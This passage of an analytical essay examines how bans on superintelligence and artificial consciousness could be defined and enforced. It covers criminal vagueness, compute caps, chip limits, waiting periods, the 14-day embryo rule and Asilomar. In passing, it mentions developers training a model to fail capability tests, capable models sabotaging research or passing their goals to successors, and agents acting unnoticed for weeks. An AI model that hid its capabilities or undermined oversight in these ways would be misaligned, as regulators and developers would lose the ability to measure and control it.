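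The recklessness standard partly solves a problem for the drafters. Developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so a ban on *intentionally* creating superintelligence would excuse almost everyone. Recklessness depends instead on the developer's state of mind before the training run, which emails and risk reports may document. But this standard also penalises candour. A company that tested its last model thoroughly and wrote that it "cannot rule out" a listed trait would have produced evidence against itself before starting on the next one, while a company that tested less would have less to explain. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces the advantage of testing less but does not remove it. This part of the bill therefore gives lawyers a reason to advise developers to measure less, although a moratorium on something hard to measure needs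 them to measure more.

The sponsors have serious reasons for drafting the ban broadly. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what more than 1,000 of its agents were doing. A narrow ban would rely on companies noticing danger promptly, which OpenAI failed to do. The sponsors also quote Meta's promise to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. Casar told Roll Call that no other industry regulates itself through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

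Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* relays a more direct defence of the vague definition from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws regularly cover categories whose edges need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone could prove a system was superintelligent, it might be too late to act. Both points are right, but experts who interpret a category usually agree on some evidence that would change their minds, and here they mostly do not. The Act's sponsors compare its 20-year sentence to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but in a nuclear case a physicist can testify that the material is plutonium.

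Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. In November he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on it might attract Republicans. Schlangen notes that the term appears only once in S.5493, undefined. A short bill on recursive self-improvement would leave a lot of harmless AI unrestricted, but it would depend entirely on that property, and Anthropic and METR could not agree whether a threshold for it had been crossed.

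### Other meanings of the same word

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain has a bill with the same aim. Two countries that each ban "superintelligence" may not have banned the same thing, so a model that is legal to build in one could be criminal in the other.

American lawmakers also disagree about how to define superintelligence. An earlier Senate bill, S.2938 of 2025, has its own definition, which Congress Docket summarises as including long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. That bill depends less on its definition because its testing requirement is based on training compute. According to the text on Congress.wiki, developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a federal testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Developers would know whether they had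 to submit a model for testing even if the word "superintelligence" were hopelessly unclear.

President Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reports. His executive order of 29 September 2026 equates "super intelligence" with all AI. A statute normally applies its own definitions, so this usage would not extend S.5493 to ordinary AI such as spam filters. But it could confuse negotiations. American and Chinese officials could agree to limit superintelligence while one side meant every AI system and the other meant a machine that does not exist yet.

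OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a limit on how far AI surpasses people. A relative limit is sensible because it does not depend on identifying the moment when AI overtakes humanity. AI overtook people at chess decades ago and has yet to overtake them at many other tasks. The limit would still require someone to measure the gap between AI and people.

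In chess that is possible. Players have Elo ratings, and if the stronger of two players is *d* points ahead, the weaker can expect a score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 0.09 per game, and at 800 points it is about 0.01, or one point in a hundred games. A regulator could set a limit of 400 points and enforce it. This works because chess has a winner, and because programs can play one another long after people have stopped being useful opponents. Research strategy and political persuasion have no such scoring system. METR's time horizons depend on timing people at the same tasks, so they can't cover tasks that no person can do, and a limit on surpassing people would have to cover those tasks. The regulator would also have to decide whether to compare AI with people working alone or with people who have AI to help them.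 If the comparison were with people using AI, each better model would raise the baseline and so permit a still better model.

### A moratorium on artificial consciousness

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a ban on a property that is even harder to detect. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" the emergence of artificial consciousness. He means that the system has experiences at all, so that it feels like something to be that system. Consciousness in this sense does not require intelligence, and even a machine far cleverer than people could lack it.

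Metzinger argues that if engineers built a conscious system that could suffer, others could easily copy it and run it in enormous numbers. He calls the result an explosion of negative phenomenology, a sudden and vast increase in bad experiences. Nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to tell when this is about to happen, and artificial suffering might take forms that people would not recognise. The systems would have no legal standing and no one to speak for them. Metzinger concludes that their makers should wait, because they would be responsible for any suffering and could avoid it by not building the systems yet.

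Metzinger also sets out four conditions that he thinks a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious, have a model of itself that it experiences as a self, and have some states that are bad for it. It must also be unable to recognize those states as representations, so that it experiences them as real. If he is right that all four are necessary, removing any one would prevent suffering. He wants research on such conditions to refine the moratorium, which could end before 2050 or continue after it, so the date is mainly a time for review.

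In a 2023 survey of American adults, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute found that 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

### What researchers can know they are risking

Because there is no test for consciousness, Metzinger's ban relies on the researcher's intentions and knowledge. The "directly aims at" half is easier to apply. A referee can read grant applications and ask what a laboratory is trying to build, without judging whether the attempt would work. But this half covers only people who admit to the goal, and a team could hide its goal by rewriting its grant application. If one team builds a system with a particular architecture because a theory links that architecture to consciousness, and another builds the same system because it plans better, the ban stops only the first team.

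"Knowingly risks" would cover the second team if it knew of the risk, but what the team can know depends on which theory of consciousness it accepts.

| View | What consciousness requires | Would a new AI agent on ordinary chips risk it? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | A workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts information to specialised parts of the system | Possibly, if its architecture includes one |
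| Higher-order theories | The right kind of representation of the system's own mental states | Possibly, if it monitors itself in that way |
| Integrated information theory | Hardware whose parts affect one another in a highly integrated way | Hardly at all, whatever software it runs |
| Biological views | Processes found in living bodies or brains | No |

Two careful researchers can therefore assess the same project and reach different answers. Say one gives a 40% chance to the theories on which software can be conscious, and a 10% chance that the project meets their requirements if they are true. Her estimate of the risk is 4%. Her colleague agrees on the 10% but gives those theories only a 5% chance, so his estimate is 0.5%. If a referee set the threshold at 1%, she would have to stop and he could continue. No experiment on the system would settle who was right, because they disagree about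 what its result would mean. The rule would also restrain the researchers who worry most about machine consciousness while exempting those who are sincerely certain it is impossible or have never considered it, because they never knowingly take the risk.

A referee could avoid this by asking what a reasonable researcher would know, but the rule might then cover nearly all frontier AI. In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers thought it reasonable to put the chance at 50% or more that developers would, within a decade, build extended language models with the main features that theories associate with consciousness. He also thought it reasonable to put the chance that such systems would be conscious at 50% or more, which makes at least 25% overall. Anyone who accepts those figures knows of a risk. Metzinger's moratorium could therefore stop a few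 small academic projects or the whole AI industry, depending on whose estimate the referee used, and the text includes no guidance on choosing one.

### Better measures, or none

Better science would help, but it is unlikely to arrive in time. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators. Whoever enforces a ban could check systems against such a list. But the list assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which supporters of biological views deny, and the theories behind it are in dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of global workspace theory and integrated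 information theory on 256 people, using predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed in advance, and some of the results went against each theory.

Behaviour is an even worse guide to whether a language model is conscious. Flinching from injury or choosing a painkiller is decent evidence that an animal feels pain, but Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch point out that a language model has learned from human writing about feelings, so it can reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything. A developer can also train a model to deny being conscious or to insist that it is, in which case a test based on what the model writes would measure the training.

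In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness*, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland argues that everything scientists know about consciousness comes from studying living organisms, and that nobody can show how far that knowledge applies to machines. He thinks people go beyond the evidence when they say that the right software would be conscious, or that only living things can be, and that the only justified answer is that we do not know. If he is right, Metzinger's moratorium may reach 2050 with the question still unanswered, and would then either lapse or go on indefinitely. McClelland does think that ethics should concentrate on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A system that experienced colours but was not sentient would be conscious but unable to suffer. A ban covering only sentient systems might therefore achieve most of what Metzinger wants, but it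 would still require a way to tell which systems are sentient.

Critics can also accept the uncertainty and still reject the moratorium. *How to Deal with Risks of AI Suffering* (Leonard Dung, 2023) argues that any approach should do good, guide action, be feasible and fit how little people know. Metzinger's proposal does well on the last criterion because it starts from that lack of knowledge. It does poorly on guiding action, for the reasons above, and on feasibility, because the companies most likely to create a conscious system by accident have a great deal of money at stake. Critics can also challenge its moral premise. Metzinger gives the suffering of artificial minds far more weight than any happiness they might have, and someone who counted both would want to know which was more likely before supporting a ban.

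Butlin and the AI researcher Theodoros Lappas offer an alternative in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They want organisations to commit publicly to five principles. Research should aim mainly at understanding and assessing consciousness in AI, to prevent mistreatment. Organisations should build conscious systems only if doing so contributes significantly to that aim and they have effective ways to minimise suffering. Organisations should also proceed in phases, share what they learn unless it would help irresponsible people, and avoid overconfident claims in public.

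Under these principles, someone still has to judge whether a system might be conscious, but a mistake does less damage. A referee who wrongly suspects consciousness in a project can ask for safeguards at the next phase, whereas under a moratorium the same mistake ends the project. The principles also let research on measuring consciousness continue. Metzinger's wording might forbid some of that research, because the best way to test a theory may be to build what it describes. But the commitments are voluntary, so an organisation that found them expensive could drop them, and Casar's complaint about AI companies' promises would apply here too.

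### What happens to vague laws

Metzinger's text would need a government to turn it into law. S.5493 would carry prison sentences, and American courts can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at" its meaning. Later judgments put more weight on the danger that police and prosecutors would enforce a vague law as they pleased.

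Two cases come fairly close to the problems of S.5493. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough. The Court found that these uncertainties together made the clause too vague. A jury deciding whether an unlisted trait "could lead to" superintelligence would face something similar. *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) concerned a Pennsylvania law that imposed duties, backed by criminal penalties, on doctors performing abortions when a fetus "may be viable". Doctors disagreed about what probability of survival counted as viable, and some refused to put a number on it. The Court found the law vague, and thought the vagueness was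 made worse because the law could punish a doctor for an honest mistake.

The government would have good replies to a vagueness challenge. In *Johnson* the Court also wrote that it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did, and in a prosecution under S.5493 the court would have an actual model to examine. Congress already uses an imprecise test to ban "analogues" of illegal drugs, which are substances with a substantially similar chemical structure and effect. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Court declined to treat that law as too vague, partly because prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what he was dealing with. A recklessness requirement protects defendants less than a knowledge requirement does, but it still gives them some protection. The hacking trait would probably survive a challenge, since a court can see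 a model break into a network. A conviction for building something that exceeds people at "most" tasks looks much more doubtful.

A law against AI models with listed traits can do harm even if no case reaches the Supreme Court. If nearly every frontier developer already has a model with a listed trait, prosecutors could charge any of them, and their choice might depend on which company the administration disliked. Cautious lawyers would tell smaller laboratories and universities to avoid any work the law might cover, which would stop some safety research that requires a capable model. Bolder companies would look for ways around the law. From 1994 to 2004, the United States banned certain semi-automatic rifles with two or more listed features, such as a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed the features and went on selling very similar rifles. An AI developer could similarly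 train a model to fail the tests for a listed trait, and that would be harder to detect than a change to a rifle's parts.

Vague bans can still change behaviour, as Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 did. The Act bans the supply of almost anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", with exceptions for alcohol, tobacco, caffeine and a few others. Parliament wanted to stop chemists from inventing a new legal drug each time it banned an old one, which is much the same reason for naming superintelligence in a ban instead of a method of building it. The government's own drug advisers had warned that nobody could unequivocally prove that a substance was psychoactive without relying on human experience. To enforce the Act, prosecutors came to depend on laboratory tests that measure whether a substance acts on the same receptors as known drugs. By the government's 2018 review of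 the Act, hundreds of shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs, but street dealers had taken over much of the trade, so the ban worked best on sellers who operated openly.

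## Limits on something countable instead: days, chips and computing power

British prosecutors had to find a laboratory test that could stand in for "psychoactive" after Parliament had passed the law. Drafters can also choose a proxy at the start, as many people who want to restrict AI have done. Some would cap the computing power used to train a model. Others would limit the share of a company's chips that can be used for research, or make the company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. In a much older example, British law has imposed a 14-day limit on embryo research since 1990.

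### Counting to fourteen

In 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise it on IVF. One of the committee's hardest questions was whether researchers could experiment on human embryos and then destroy them. Some people believed that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being, while others believed that it is just a collection of cells. No experiment could settle this, because the two sides did not disagree about the biology.

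The committee asked how long researchers should be free to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory, and chose not to say when life begins. It wrote that answers about when life begins are "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements", according to *The beginning of becoming a human* (2024). In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985), Warnock explained that there was no point in recommending a law that Parliament would never pass or that nobody could enforce. The committee's 1984 report proposed a limit of 14 days from fertilisation, as an American advisory board had done in 1979. In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to keep an embryo alive for longer.

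The committee had biological reasons for choosing a number close to 14. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, writes that it put the start of neural development at about day 17 and subtracted a few days, so that the embryo could not possibly feel pain. Shortly after day 14, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so the committee could argue that no definite individual existed yet. The limit was a compromise between people who disagreed about the embryo's moral status, and Chan stresses that the committee never claimed an embryo suddenly gains that status on day 15.

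In 2017 Warnock explained why the committee had recommended a limit in days rather than a stage of development. With a stage limit, a researcher accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was developing unusually slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," she wrote, and inspectors can check records. She admitted that the number was partly arbitrary and could have been slightly different.

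The 1990 Act combines the two approaches. It forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared, and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest, not counting any time the embryo spent frozen. Researchers therefore cannot keep an embryo longer because it is developing slowly. Scher and colleagues use the same legal device in their draft treaty. Inspectors would assume that anyone who broke its limits on AI development without permission was trying to create superintelligence, and nobody would have to prove that the system was superintelligent or would have become so.

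For most of its history, the 14-day rule did not restrict researchers in practice, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. According to Warnock, nobody had got past nine days before 2016. The rule's first 26 years are therefore weak evidence that a proxy limit can hold back people who want to exceed it.

Better evidence comes from 2016, when an American team and a British team grew embryos for almost two weeks and both stopped by day 14. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (2021) points out that the law required only the British team to stop, while the American team was following an international norm. Chan thinks the exact number mattered less than having some limit that people accepted as legitimate, backed by a regulator and criminal penalties. It probably also helped that nobody stood to make billions of dollars by growing embryos for longer.

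### Embryos with no day zero

Biologists can now use stem cells to grow structures that resemble early embryos, without an egg or sperm. Chan points out that these embryo models have no "day zero" from which to start counting. Cloned embryos have no fertilisation date either, so in 2008 Parliament changed the law to count from the day the process of creating the embryo began. That works for cloning because a cloned embryo, like a fertilised one, starts as a single cell and goes through the usual stages.

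Researchers can still easily count the days since they put stem cells in a dish, but because embryo models can skip stages, the count no longer shows how far development has gone. After five days, one clump of cells might look like a 12-day embryo, while another might never look like an embryo at all. Neither would match an ordinary five-day embryo.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many laboratories follow, has tried several replacements. In 2016 it applied the 14-day limit to embryo-like structures with "human organismal potential", the potential to become a human organism. Chan notes that the only way to find out whether a structure has that potential may be to grow it past the limit.

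In its 2021 guidelines, the society tried a proxy based on the tissues a model contained. Models that included all the supporting tissues, such as the cells that form the placenta, counted as "integrated" and needed a full ethical review. Scientists only had to report the others. The guidelines also removed growing real embryos past 14 days from the list of prohibited research and left countries to decide, after public discussion, whether to allow it.

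The ingredients rule lasted four years. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025), by a working group of the society, describes newer models that skip the early stages and form a yolk sac and a primitive streak. Some types of model develop in an organised way without placental cells, so they could have avoided review under the 2021 wording. The paper recommends reviewing every three-dimensional model designed to resemble an embryo. It also recommends that each project have its own time limit, tied to the developmental milestones it is studying, and that nobody try to grow a model to the point where it could survive.

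The society revised its guidelines in 2025, but Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, still see gaps. A laboratory could spread the work of building a complete model across several research protocols, which could delay the special review. The line between an embryo model and a model of one structure is also unclear. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2026) reports that most countries do not regard the models as embryos, but that Australian law and a Dutch proposal treat some of them as equivalent to embryos.

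Some scientists still follow the 14-day rule. In *A single small molecule-based human embryo model reveals V-ATPase requirement* (2026), a team in Saudi Arabia cites the rule and reports keeping its models for no more than 10 days. Clark and colleagues mention other models that grew for up to 21 days.

The 14-day limit for real embryos may soon change. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, recommended a new maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, which the regulator would enforce as a condition of their licence. The council hopes this research will lead to fewer miscarriages and more successful IVF. Thirty days is well past the start of neural development, so the Warnock committee's reasoning about pain cannot support the new limit.

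### What makes a proxy hold

A proxy needs a causal link to the property it replaces. For embryos, the link between age and stage of development is very stable, because a 14-day-old embryo in 2026 is at much the same stage as one in 1990. Days are just as easy to count for embryo models, but the count does not reliably indicate their stage of development.

Counting also has to be easy and hard to dispute. An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records without being an expert on embryos. Someone also needs the power to revise the limit when the science changes, as Parliament did for cloning. But if the limit is too easy to revise, the people it restrains will keep asking to raise it. Warnock opposed an early extension partly for this reason, although she believed scientists could learn a surprising amount from two or three extra days.

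### A cap on training compute

Computing power is easier to count than any capability. To estimate the total used to train a typical language model, developers multiply six by the number of parameters used per token and by the number of training tokens. Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Inspectors can compare such an estimate with the number of chips and how long they ran.

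More training compute also generally makes models better. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because, they write, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft agreement would let anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to any of them.

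The cap is deliberately below the frontier. Between 50 and 100 existing models, including DeepSeek-V3, already exceeded it in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and they expect training methods to improve. Miotti had proposed the same 10²⁴ limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). He called it an imperfect proxy and wanted governments to review it at least once a year.

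The draft also limits chips, to stop people from training large models in secret. Any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Chips would count as a group if they were in the same place, were connected by a fast enough link, or worked together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

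The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on computing power. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Chips rarely run at full speed in practice, so reaching 10²⁴ would probably take four years or more. A cheat could secretly link several small clusters, but that would already break the rules, and inspectors would have to detect it.

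A cap on training applies to large projects whatever their purpose, so it is hard to evade by rewriting a grant application. It also restricts some harmless projects. A big model for medical research might exceed 10²⁴ FLOP without bringing superintelligence any closer, so the draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other work that officials consider safe. Officials would then have to judge whether a project was safe, but a developer without an exemption would know that the cap applied.

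The European Union's AI Act is more flexible. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", so its developer has extra duties, but the developer may argue that its model does not carry that risk. This exception is reasonable for safety paperwork, but in a moratorium it would bring back arguments about individual cases, such as whether an embryo is developing unusually slowly.

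The cap does not cover improvements that require little training. A model can solve harder problems if its user gives it more time or better tools, and the draft does not count prompting as training. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. The small model's total would not include the compute that went into the large one.

Models that exist before the cap begins are a more serious problem. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a halt had to come before anyone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that, governments would need to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would be more intrusive. The AI-driven acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic may still fall short of substantial automation, but the draft's assumption that existing models are safe to leave in use now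 looks much weaker.

### How quickly the cap drifts

The link between compute and capability also changes over time, because researchers find more efficient ways to train. Suppose that the compute needed for some fixed capability falls *g*-fold each year. A capability that needs *C* FLOP today will need *C* / *g*ᵗ after *t* years, and it will fit under a cap of *K* when

*t* = ln(*C* / *K*) / ln(*g*).

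If a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, *C* / *K* is 100. The capability becomes legal after about 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and after two years if *g* is 10.

The limit on chips weakens in the same way. To keep stopping the same capability, officials would have to divide the permitted cluster size by *g* every year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Years until a 10²⁶ capability fits under a 10²⁴ cap | Years until the 16-chip limit would have to be one chip |
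|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 7.8 | 4.7 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 5.3-fold | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Scher and colleagues take their threefold yearly fall from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's team estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The ends of that interval correspond to *g* of about 5.3 and 1.8, so the study is consistent with a cap lasting anywhere from less than three years to nearly eight. The study measured performance at predicting text, and the compute needed for hacking or research may fall at a different rate.

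Later work gives reasons both to raise and to lower the estimate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and others used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and found somewhat faster gains in training efficiency, though broadly in line with earlier estimates. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the historical gain came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones. If they are right, efficiency may improve more slowly for developers under a low cap, and the cap would stay effective longer than the table suggests.

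Both papers came out before AI sped up research as much as it apparently has in 2026. If training efficiency were now improving twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the cap would last 2.1 years instead of 4.2. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's estimate covers progress from every source, including more chips, not just training efficiency.

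Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals about 1.8 years of ordinary progress at a threefold yearly rate. Another invention of that size could use up nearly half of the 4.2 years at once, perhaps before officials knew about it.

### Rules about how companies use their chips

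Lifland and colleagues propose rules that do not depend on a fixed number of FLOP. One option would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside users and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including training more capable models. Raising the share for outside users to 100% would create a complete pause, so a government could use the same system to slow development or stop it.

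Enforcing the 25% share directly would be difficult, because auditors would have to distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues propose that auditors check publication instead. With limited exceptions, the company would have to release all the code and results from that share of its compute. It would have little reason to do secret capabilities research with that compute, because its competitors would get the results too.

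This is a clever substitute, but publishing something does not make it safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, owes much to safety researchers and helped make chatbots commercially successful. If a company published a similar discovery under this rule, the whole industry could use it. The rule for outside users also has a gap, because a customer might use the model for AI research. Auditors would therefore need to know who the customers were and roughly what they were doing.

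A percentage limit also allows more compute as the total grows. If a company that uses half its compute to develop new models has to cut that share to 5%, its development compute initially falls tenfold. But if its total compute triples each year, development compute will return to its old level in about 2.1 years. If training efficiency also triples each year, the 5% will achieve as much as the old 50% after little more than one year. A fixed cap at least does not rise when a company buys more chips.

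Lifland and colleagues expect the percentages to change. They want the government to measure the capabilities of frontier models, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and to adjust the shares if progress is too fast. The index could miss another advance like Anthropic's Model 2, but a measurement too rough to convict anyone could still be good enough to decide whether next year's share should be 70% or 80%.

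They call their rules "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk, and would ideally have independent assessors estimate the risk itself. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, or about 11% over a year. Such a limit would let a company move faster when it had good evidence of safety. But they accept that these estimates are subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. Counting chip-hours leaves less room for such misuse.

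### A waiting period for new models

Waiting periods are a more direct way to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei, quoted by Häggström, proposes a law barring developers from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland and colleagues suggest a longer wait, perhaps nine months from the end of training.

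Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. Häggström considers 14 days almost worthless. Even if developers need six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, and all progress stops during each wait, he argues, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

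He assumes that progress stops during the wait, which he acknowledges is generous to Anthropic. Researchers can keep working with the old model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by only *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days, because researchers still do work in that time that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model.

| Wait per model | Total if progress stops, over six models | Delay if each model speeds research by 25% | Delay if each model doubles its speed |
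|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days | 270 days |
| 9 months | 4.5 years | 11 months | 27 months |

A 14-day rule would therefore slow AI development even less than Häggström's figure suggests. The nine-month rule might slow it more than the table shows, because companies may release several models in that time and would have to work with one several generations old.

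A waiting period could still help if testers find a problem with the model before it has influenced its successor. Lifland and colleagues want a delay partly because a capable model might sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. But OpenAI needed nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing in July. An investigation that slow would leave almost none of a 14-day wait for acting on the findings.

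Anthropic has also delayed a model for longer than this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Häggström, Amodei will not adopt the longer waiting periods without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do.

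Days are easy to count, but this rule also depends on things that are hard to measure. Anthropic's promise covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so somebody has to decide which models do. A company could release many small improvements and argue that none was significant. The promise is also limited to research *aimed* at improving capabilities, but a model that fixes a bug in the training software may improve the next model without anyone intending it.

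It is also unclear when the 14 days should begin, which is much the same problem as with the embryo models. Developers save versions of a model during training, and often keep training it after release. If a company updated one model every week for a year, the model might never have a finishing date. A regulator could count from the first saved version, but that version might be much weaker than the one the company used a month later.

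### Who changes the number

The embryo limit could stay the same for 36 years because embryos develop no faster than they used to. A compute cap becomes looser every year unless someone revises it, so the procedure for revising it matters more than the initial number.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would last 30 days, and either the United States or China could veto keeping it longer. Vetoes make sense in a treaty between rivals, but here they favour whichever country wants a looser limit. That country can refuse every change while better training methods make it possible to build more capable models under the same thresholds.

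Negotiators could reverse this by writing the reductions into the treaty. The cap might fall to a third of its previous level each year unless both countries voted to keep it unchanged. A country that wanted a looser limit would need the other's consent. If training methods improved more slowly than expected, the cap would become too strict, but the two governments could agree to correct that.

Even an automatic reduction would work for only a few years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that was cut threefold each year would fall to 10²² in 4.2 years, and 16 H100s can reach that in about a week. Inspectors would soon have to watch ordinary university laboratories and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case, so their draft also restricts research into more efficient training.

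## Lists of forbidden experiments: recombinant DNA and AI research

A cap can limit countable things such as chips or training runs, but research produces ideas, which can't be counted. People who want to restrict research therefore usually have to list the kinds of work that must stop. Biologists wrote such a list in 1974 to guard against a hazard that nobody had measured or observed.

### The experiment Paul Berg put off

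In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. When his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped bacterium carrying the virus's genes might spread among people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg consulted other scientists and then postponed the experiment.

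There was little evidence about who was right. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the several million people who received them showed no sign of extra cancers. But none of them had been exposed to bacteria carrying the virus's genes, and the only direct way to test that danger was to create such bacteria.

By 1973 such experiments had become much easier. Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used an enzyme to join pieces of bacterial DNA. "Now we can combine any DNA," somebody said. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge.

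### Two types of experiment

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily defer two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). The first was building new plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass on) that might make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to make toxins. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. Scientists could still put other animal DNA into bacteria, but the 11 signatories wanted them to weigh such plans carefully.

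The signatories admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They could not set a limit on the danger, so they defined the forbidden experiments by the materials used. A biologist could tell from a plan whether an experiment was on the list without estimating how dangerous it was. They also exempted combinations of antibiotic resistance that bacteria already carried in nature.

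Even so, the journal *Nature* dropped a word when it printed the Berg letter, which led the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson to think the letter prohibited work he had been doing for years.

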